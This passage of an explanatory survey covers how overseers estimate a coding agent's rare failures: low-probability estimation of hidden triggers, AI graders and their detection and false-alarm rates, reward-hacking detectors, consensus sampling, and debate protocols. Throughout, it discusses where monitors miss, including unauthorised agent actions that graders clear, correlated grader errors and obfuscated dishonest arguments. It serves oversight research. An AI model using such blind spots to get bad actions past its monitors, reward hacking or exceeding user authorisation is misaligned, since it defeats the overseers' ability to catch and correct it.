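The ranking partly depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their measure is undefined for estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An overseer could not do this, because the true probabilities are what they are trying to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. Activation extrapolation never returned zero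 but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. One reason is that it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they may not be.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that, like subset simulation, approaches the rare event in stages, but moves through the model's internal activity instead of through possible prompts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better. Overseers worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk, if they can tolerate the false alarms.

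Wu and Hilton had a further reason to pursue activation extrapolation, even though it had performed worse than importance sampling. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number, finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But anyone who knows what the model computes can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only once somebody has factored RSA-2048 poses a similar problem.

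The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes how overseers might look for such triggers. They would choose a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible situation some probability, however small, and estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model would be very unlikely to meet it by accident. An estimate above the level expected from accidents would suggest a hidden trigger. Nobody can yet do this for a large model. In the experiments, each input token was independent of the others, and the event was the model outputting a particular token, which a simple filter could have blocked.

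### Networks that the theory covers

The strongest results so far concern *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), networks in which each layer feeds only into the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study these networks before training, when their weights are still random. They aim to estimate a network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network.

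The algorithm starts with the means, variances and correlations of the inputs. It then calculates how each layer's weights and activation functions change these statistics, working from the first layer to the output. These statistics would be enough to describe a bell curve completely, so the algorithm also tracks statistics called *cumulants*, which measure how far the distribution departs from one. Tracking higher-order cumulants gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

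For a network with layers of *n* units, random sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The researchers prove that their best algorithm needs only about *n*/ε², making it roughly *n* times as fast. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small ε. The error is an average over random networks. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

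The algorithm also did well at estimating how often an output would cross a high threshold, which was a rare event. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it had a typical error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, a hundred times too rare for that many random runs to measure.

The Center has been extending the theory in several directions, with the following results:

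| Problem | Progress |
|---|---|
| Some random mathematical problems, such as how many solutions a random logical formula has | Mechanistic methods compete with sampling |
| Wide random multilayer perceptrons of fixed depth | Proof and experiments show an advantage over sampling |
| Very deep or narrow random perceptrons | Open |
| Perceptrons with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights | Partial progress reported in 2025 |
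| Trained networks in general, including language models | Open |

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the methods behind the first row. In 2026 the Center also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random perceptrons, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the paper's algorithm can handle some networks before training. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The researchers expect this to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the current algorithm would ignore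 them.

If mechanistic estimation works, developers could use it to train models as well as to measure their failure rates. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. Ordinary training can only correct failures that occur during training, but a mechanistic estimate could in principle let developers train against a failure that had never happened.

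### Whether usable explanations exist

All of this depends on large trained networks having explanations that a developer can find with reasonable effort. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this conjecture is bold. If it is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play.

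The Alignment Research Center argues that explanations should exist because an object's structure should fit into a description about as large as the object itself. It says that a network with far more structure than its parameters could hold would be an "outrageous coincidence". The explanation does not need to cover everything the network does, because the estimator can treat anything without structure as random.

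The Center concedes that an explanation is of little practical use if nobody can find it. It therefore proposes a stronger version of the principle, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation step by step. It conjectures that for every training algorithm *T* there is an explaining algorithm *E* that takes at most about as long to run. The reasoning is that training creates structure with only limited computing power, so an algorithm with similar resources should be able to keep track of it. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training the network, the total would double, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

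This reply makes explanations that need little computation plausible, but nobody has produced one for a trained language model. The Center's ideas about how to produce one are still changing. It had suggested that a good explanation might be a compressed version of the weights, but said in 2026 that this does not work quite as first stated. A network might first apply a function to its own weights that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the useful structure might then be in that function's output instead of in the weights.

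The stronger principle would also guarantee accuracy only on average over random training runs, so the estimate for the coding agent's overseers' one particular model could be far off. The overseers would also need a mathematical description of the agent's inputs, but they have only a log of past jobs. The present algorithms assume that inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. The overseers could train another model to generate realistic jobs and analyse the two models together, but the estimate would then apply to the generated jobs and could miss any trigger that the generator never produces.

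## Using AI graders to check every output

Nobody can yet calculate a language model's failure rate from its weights, so overseers have to check its actions. An AI grader can read all 1,000,000 of them far more cheaply than people can. This removes sampling misses, where a bad action is never read. But the grader usually judges less reliably than a careful reviewer, so it adds review misses, where a bad action is read but not caught.

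A grader's *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of bad actions that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of good actions that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of graders, reports the miss rate instead, which is 1 − *d*. Many graders give each action a suspicion score, and overseers choose the threshold score at which an action is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but raises more false alarms.

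Suppose that 10 of the coding agent's million actions are bad, and that the grader flags 90 per cent of bad actions and 0.5 per cent of good ones. It then flags 9 bad actions and about 5,000 good ones. Only about one flagged action in 560 is bad, but people can check them all with about half of their 10,000 reviews and find the 9 bad ones. A random sample of 10,000 actions would most likely have included no bad ones.

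The overseers can spend the other 5,000 or so reviews on a random sample of the unflagged actions. This sample has only a 1 in 200 chance of including the tenth bad action, so its main use is to put an upper limit on how many bad actions the grader could have missed. If the whole sample is clean, the rule of three puts that limit at about 600. This is twice the limit from 10,000 clean random reviews, so using the grader lets the overseers catch far more bad actions but guarantee less about the rest.

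The grader's false-alarm rate determines whether reviewers can check every flag. At 5 per cent, the grader would flag 50,000 good actions. The reviewers could check only a fifth of the flags, so they would find about 2 of the 10 bad actions.

### How accurate graders are

The closest published match to this example is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a grader that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command, after fixed rules have let through low-risk actions such as reading files. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the grader's false-alarm rate was 0.4 per cent. The grader missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

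This grader works in two stages. A quick first pass raises false alarms on 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The grader then reasons at length about the actions it flagged. This removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate to 17 per cent.

People in a hurry can be much worse than a grader at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while the agent kept asking for permission to run commands. In each session, one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the grader blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests blocked only about 5 per cent. They were clicking through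 prompts in a test environment, so the result is weak evidence about how a reviewer would do when studying one action with the log open. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other tests concern *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the check on its work without doing the task. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive general-purpose models as graders on about 5,000 cases. The two best graders that completed the test were right 93 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2 and 3.5 per cent of the good cases. The worst grader wrongly flagged 35 per cent. The four best graders with complete results had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on long records of tool use, the material most like a coding agent's log, than on the rest. Quan and colleagues note that these records also differed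 in other ways, such as the kinds of hacking they contained.

How many hacks a grader catches also depends on what it reads. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded agents' work on command-line tasks, at a threshold that gave 5 per cent false alarms. It caught 82 per cent of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, 62 per cent when the researchers had rewritten the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and 44 per cent when it saw only the actions and their results. Yet Anthropic found that its own grader did better without the agent's commentary or command results. Quan and colleagues found that removing the reasoning helped one small model and hurt a stronger one. Overseers therefore need to measure their own grader's detection rate on the kind of input it will receive.

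Accuracy also varies with the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four older open graders with 6,642 human labels on responses that models gave under attack, and found that the graders' accuracy often fell close to chance. The labels covered only responses that another grader had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the four graders would presumably do better on ordinary traffic.

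The same researchers found that false alarms accounted for much of the apparent success of some attacks. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the response that a grader rates most likely to be harmful. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless responses, 10,000 harmless responses would produce about ten "successes".

### When the misses share a cause

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the grader identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's history.

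Misses of this kind can make the overseers' estimate badly wrong. After confirming 9 bad actions among the flags, they divide by the detection rate of 0.9 and conclude that there were about 10 in all. Suppose the grader catches every leaked password and deleted test, but never catches an action that the user didn't authorise. Its 90 per cent detection rate came from a test in which a tenth of the bad actions were unauthorised. If a new project leads the agent to take 300 unauthorised actions, the grader will flag none of them, and the overseers will still believe they have missed only one. Their only remaining safeguard is their random sample of 5,000 unflagged actions, which has a 22 per cent chance of containing none of the 300.

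The earlier formula for missing every failure can include errors of judgement. Suppose each bad action has a probability *q* of being examined, and the examiner, whether a person or a grader, recognises a fraction *d* of the bad actions examined. Each bad action is then caught with probability *qd*, so the chance that all *k* bad actions escape is

(1 − *qd*)^*k*.

| Check | *q* | *d* | Chance that 10 bad actions all escape | Chance that 300 all escape |
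|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 per cent, perfect reviewers | 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Random 1 per cent, reviewers who recognise half | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Random 1 per cent, reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 0.01 | 0.136 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Grader on every action | 1 | 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

The figure in the last row is far too low, because the formula assumes that the grader's judgements are independent. Suppose instead that all ten bad actions are of one kind, and that the grader has a 90 per cent chance of recognising that kind. The chance that all ten escape is then 10 per cent, a billion times the figure in the table. Running the same grader again would hardly reduce that chance.

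### Correcting a measured failure rate

Developers also use graders to estimate how often a model fails, as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment. The share of outputs that a grader flags, *m*, is not the failure rate, *p*, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

*m* = *d* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. To estimate *d* and *f*, people establish the ground truth for a small set of outputs, and the developer runs the grader on the same set.

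Suppose a grader flags 5 per cent of the coding agent's status reports as misleading. Reviewers have labelled 100 misleading reports and 500 honest ones, of which the grader flagged 90 and 10. So *d* is 0.9, *f* is 0.02, and the corrected failure rate is 0.03/0.88, or 3.4 per cent. The labels are a sample too, and the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² · *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*_good + *p*² · *d*(1 − *d*)/*n*_bad ] / (*d* − *f*)²,

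where *n* is the number of graded reports and *n*_good and *n*_bad are the numbers of labelled ones. Grading more reports shrinks only the first term. Even with an unlimited number, the 95 per cent interval in this example runs from about 2 to 5 per cent. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the reviewers should label more honest reports. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for dividing the labels, which starts with a small pilot set.

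A developer who only needs to show that the failure rate is below some limit α can adjust the limit instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces α with *f* + (*d* − *f*) · α. To show that fewer than 5 per cent of reports are misleading, the developer in the example must show that the grader would flag fewer than 6.4 per cent, allowing for uncertainty in *d* and *f*.

The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. In the running example, the grader flags about 5,009 actions in a million, of which about 5,000 are false alarms and 9 are real failures. Overseers would therefore need an almost exact estimate of the number of false alarms. If they estimated the false-alarm rate from 10,000 labelled good actions, the standard error of the corrected failure rate would be about 790 in a million, when the true rate is 10. Reviewing each flag works much better because it removes the false alarms,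 so overseers then need to know only the detection rate. Measuring that rate requires a collection of known bad actions, and Anthropic had only 52 real ones. Overseers can plant artificial ones, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own mistakes.

The correction remains valid if bad outputs are more common in real use than among the labelled ones, as long as *d* and *f* stay the same, but they may change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy changed with the model, the attack and the subject. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small labelled sets make corrected estimates unstable, and that its own diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the labelled outputs and later ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction in which the grader's error rates can differ between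 regions of outputs. Overseers should collect new labels whenever the agent changes, especially if its developer has trained it against the grader.

### Why graders need some ground truth

Flags alone cannot show how often a system fails. If a grader flags 5 per cent of reports, it may be perfect and those reports misleading, or there may be no misleading reports and every flag may be a false alarm. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a similar limit for *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent of them are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

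The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, a coding agent completes the same jobs, produces the same code and states 90 per cent confidence each time. In one world, 90 per cent of the code works, so the calibration error is 0. In the other, 50 per cent works, so the error is 0.4. A grader given only the jobs, the code and the stated confidence has the same information in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate. That estimate will be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them, however capable the grader is and however many queries it makes.

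Wang shows that the worst-case error of any method without true labels is at least min(*L*, 1)/2, where *L* limits how fast the calibration gap can change as stated confidence changes. This bound is one half when *L* is 1 or more. That extreme requires a gap of 1, which is possible only if the model is always right when its stated confidence is 0 per cent, or always wrong when it is 100 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, the gap cannot exceed 0.9.

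The argument also assumes that the truth can vary while everything the grader sees stays fixed. This is reasonable for a claim about a server the grader cannot inspect, but less so for arithmetic, where the question and answer determine whether the answer is right, or for code the grader can run, since running it provides a kind of ground truth. The theorem concerns worst-case calibration error, so it doesn't rule out graders recognising leaked passwords or deleted tests.

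### Adding more graders

If one grader has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of two graders is φ, then *n* graders are worth about

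*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · φ)

independent ones. On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth 2.2. With that correlation, no number of graders could be worth more than 2.6.

All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where Kohli expected less than one if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single grader 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best single grader beat the panel. These questions are about language, and people disagree on many of them, so the numbers may not carry over to a coding agent's log. But other papers have also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike if the models were accurate or came from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different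 kinds of grader tended to go wrong in the same places. When nine graders clear an action, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent verdicts would be.

Votes can also decide which outputs a system releases. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have several copies of a model vote on each answer. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates another. Write *b* for the share of answers that are bad, and *P*_bad and *P*_good for the chances that a bad and a good answer win enough votes. The failure rate among released answers is then

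*b* · *P*_bad / (*b* · *P*_bad + (1 − *b*) · *P*_good).

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in or went wrong in some other way 62 per cent of the time. A single checker approved 21 per cent of the bad answers and 73 per cent of the good ones. If an answer needs at least three approvals out of six, a bad one passes 11 per cent of the time and a good one 95 per cent, so 15.5 per cent of released answers should be bad. The measured rate was 15.6 per cent. The paper gives the threshold as four, but its figures fit three. The system generated 2,405 answers to release 1,000, and each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In a second experiment, a customer service chatbot revealed a password 22 per cent of the time without voting and 3.2 per cent with it.

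Watts and Sokol prove that, with well-chosen settings, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, and they extrapolate to one failure in a trillion at 100 to 200 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The proof requires that some safe answer wins approval more often than any unsafe one, and that the checkers vote independently on any given answer. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the first condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. If one maths answer in 100 contains an error that every checker overlooks, at least 2.6 per cent of the released answers will be wrong, however many checkers vote. A trial with 100 answers, the number used to set up this experiment, would have a 37 per cent chance of not including that error.

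### Harms that no filter can recognise

Some harmful outputs may escape every practical grader. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves this under the cryptographic assumption that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are sealed messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to open.

One theorem concerns filters that screen prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful outputs. The adversarial source runs about as fast as the innocent one, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

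Another theorem is about filters that screen outputs. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. A filter is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially, and the theorem holds even for filters that run for longer than the model.

Both theorems show that such models exist, and they rule out a grader that is guaranteed to work on every model without examining the model's internals. But the researchers concede that the models they construct are contrived, and the proofs don't imply that the coding agent is such a model or that graders must miss ordinary misbehaviour.

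*Consensus sampling* tries to avoid such harms without recognising them. It compares how likely several models were to produce an output, instead of inspecting the output itself. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that *s* out of *n* models are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the *n* models at random and draw an output from it.
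2. Calculate the probability that each model would have given this output.
3. Release the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *n*.
4. If it isn't released, start again. After *R* failed rounds, abstain, which means giving no answer.

An output that only one model was likely to produce almost never gets through. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of unsafe outputs, the chance of releasing one is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of hiding a security flaw in their code, and the third always hides one. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 10, the chance of releasing a hidden flaw is at most one in 100 million.

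The guarantee requires *s* models with very low risk, but their errors need not be independent. If all the models share a fault, consensus sampling will reproduce it. In a talk of the same title, Kalai (2025) points out that the method suits only harms that a safe model would almost never produce. If attackers can get harmful answers from every model 5 per cent of the time, a guarantee that caps the risk at ten times that rate is nearly useless.

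The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains, with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*. *Z* measures how far the models' outputs overlap, and is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign to each output. If *Z* is 0.3 and *R* is 10, the system abstains on 3 per cent of prompts, but if *Z* is 0.01, it abstains on 90 per cent. Raising *R* to 100 would reduce that to 37 per cent, but would also make the limit on risk ten times as high. An unsafe minority cannot make the system always abstain if the safe majority overlap enough. However, Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Like two good programmers, two coding agents may rarely write the same 500 lines of code.

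## Debate: letting an opponent choose what is checked

Suppose that one of the coding agent's million actions is bad. A random sample of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. A grader that reads every action may not recognise the bad one, and even a correct flag would be one among thousands of false alarms. An opponent that knows which action is bad can tell the overseers which one it is, so they have only one action to review. *Debate* is a way to get such an opponent. Developers reward one AI system for defending a piece of work before a judge and another for exposing flaws in the work.

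Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes to a program. One AI system writes a long one and a second system reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input.
2. The coder traces the function through on that input and argues that the value is right.
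3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a version that doesn't match the documentation.

A human judge can settle this by looking up a version number, without reading the pull request. But the verdict is informative about the whole pull request only if both systems argue well. If the reviewer misses a worse bug elsewhere, or raises an objection that is easy to answer, the coder wins with bad code. Theorists have therefore looked for rules under which the side that is right can always win.

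### What perfect debaters could settle

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither side lists every fact about the two destinations, because a debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both sides always choose their best move, the end of that line shows which answer the whole tree supports. After training, developers can use the systems' answers without running debates.

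The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. Their theorem concerns an idealised debate in which a fast computer program replaces the human judge.

Working alone, such a judge can settle only problems that it can solve quickly. If one AI system may show it a solution, it can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, the class NP. In a debate, Alice can win if

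there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ … such that the judge accepts (*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …),

where *q* is the question, Alice makes the odd-numbered statements and Bob makes the even-numbered ones. As far as anyone knows, each extra turn brings harder problems within reach. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

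For example, a computer could count the prime numbers below 2^100 by going through all of the roughly 10^30 numbers one at a time, and it would only have to remember its place and the count so far. In a debate, Alice states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After 100 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether that last number is prime, which is quick.

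To pick the half with the wrong count every time, Bob must know how many primes each half contains. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power. They model human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. The task is a computation that consults the oracle, such as a plan in ordinary language with some steps that call for a person's opinion. Alice carries out the computation and writes down every step. Bob names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

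If the computation takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on *T*.

The judge must be able to hold Alice to what Alice has written, so the protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which the other parties question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A developer can do this with a language model by running it again without the earlier messages. Barnes and Christiano use the technique in *Debate update* (2020) against debaters who say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suits them. A copy that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute cannot adjust its answers to the dispute.

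People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover oracles that answer partly at random. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and her plan excludes studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that 75 per cent of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75 per cent. Small errors at many steps can add up, so the theorem assumes a limit on their combined effect. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most *K* · δ. The number of judgements grows with *K*², and it can be large even when *K* is 1. In that case the published protocol has the judge draw about 20 million samples to settle a dispute, although proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants.

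For most tasks, the bigger burden is the written argument. In the pull-request example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. People must also be able to check the whole argument, given enough time. An expert's hunch, formed over years of practice, may be right without any such argument to support it.

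### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge needs to see. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest side plays well. If a circuit of *s* two-input gates can compute the answer, that number is at most

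log₂ *s* + 3.

Take a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, which is 2^20. Alice claims that its output on a given input is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, 1,048,576 bits in all.
2. Bob names one gate, which takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads those 20 bits, then Alice's value for the named gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes 23 bits.
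4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the final gate and Alice wrote 1 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 0, an honest Alice has written every value correctly, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the true output is 1, correct values at every gate would lead to a 1 at the end, so Alice must either have written 1 for the final gate or made a mistake at some gate. In either case, Bob wins by naming that gate.

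A judge without Bob's help could check 23 gates at random, reading up to 69 bits. If one gate is faulty, this would find it about 0.002 per cent of the time.

Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to the judge's own computation. Alice writes out the computation that the judge of an ordinary debate would have done, and Bob points to an error in it. This shows that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. The problems that can be decided this way are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that also allows the computer a hint that depends only on the input's length.

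The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits one at a time, using the earlier bits to choose the next, has at most 2^ℓ different places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge therefore needs to read at least 20 bits. The paper concludes that about 20 are enough for inputs of this length however complex the problem, but its theorems don't prove this. For a circuit with a trillion gates, they prove that 43 bits are enough, which is still very few.

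The theorem concerns only the number of bits, not how hard each one is to establish. A single bit could be the answer to a question that takes an engineer all day. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, though in the circuit example Bob needs no more than Alice, since he can find the faulty gate by recomputing them all.

The coding agent's log is already a kind of transcript, and 20 bits are enough to identify any of its million actions. With a good opponent, the overseers could use their 10,000 reviews to check the opponent's 10,000 strongest accusations. But unlike a list of gate values, the log has no agreed rule for deciding whether each entry is right, so the opponent has to recognise the bad action and give the overseers a reason they can check.

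### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in every role, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses the unfactored number RSA-2048. A quick test proves that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no smaller factors, and split this into the claims that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could go on to factor the number. Splitting the ranges again repeats the problem. After ten splits there are 1,024 ranges. If one of them contains the factor and the honest debater has to guess at each split, the debate ends at the false claim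 once in 1,024 attempts, the same rate as if a judge picked a range at random.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anybody, because a search for factors looks nothing like a proof that a primality test works. The physics arguments were much harder to tell apart. To build one, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater will end up with many false statements to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

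The judge can't reject every long argument in which somebody alleges an unspecified mistake, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments. One already had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. A dishonest opponent can truthfully point out how many steps there are and claim that one of them must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust arguments that are either small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

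Programmers face the same difficulty. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't be sure where they are, and quite possibly the programmer who wrote it can't either.

### Debating probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is meant for such cases. Bob, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to put sensible probabilities on Alice's claims. Alice, the *prover*, has to show where those probabilities are wrong:

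1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice declares Bob's probability too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are".
4. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The rule turns these into a new probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction that Alice declared, Alice gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses.
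6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
7. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and each round counts for more than the one before. Alice also has a chance of a small opening reward, which grows with the probability Bob gave to her answer.

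In the earlier protocols, Bob chose which part to examine, so a flaw that Bob couldn't find went unpunished. Here Alice chooses, and if neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Suppose that Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can declare that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This makes the main claim certainly false, although each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true. Now Alice picks a subclaim and declares 90 per cent too low. If a person judges it next, it turns out to be true nine times in ten, and Alice gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and Alice loses 0.9. The average gain is

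0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice's average gain is also zero if she declares that 90 per cent is too high. To gain on average, she would have to know something about the location of the flaw that Bob's probabilities leave out.

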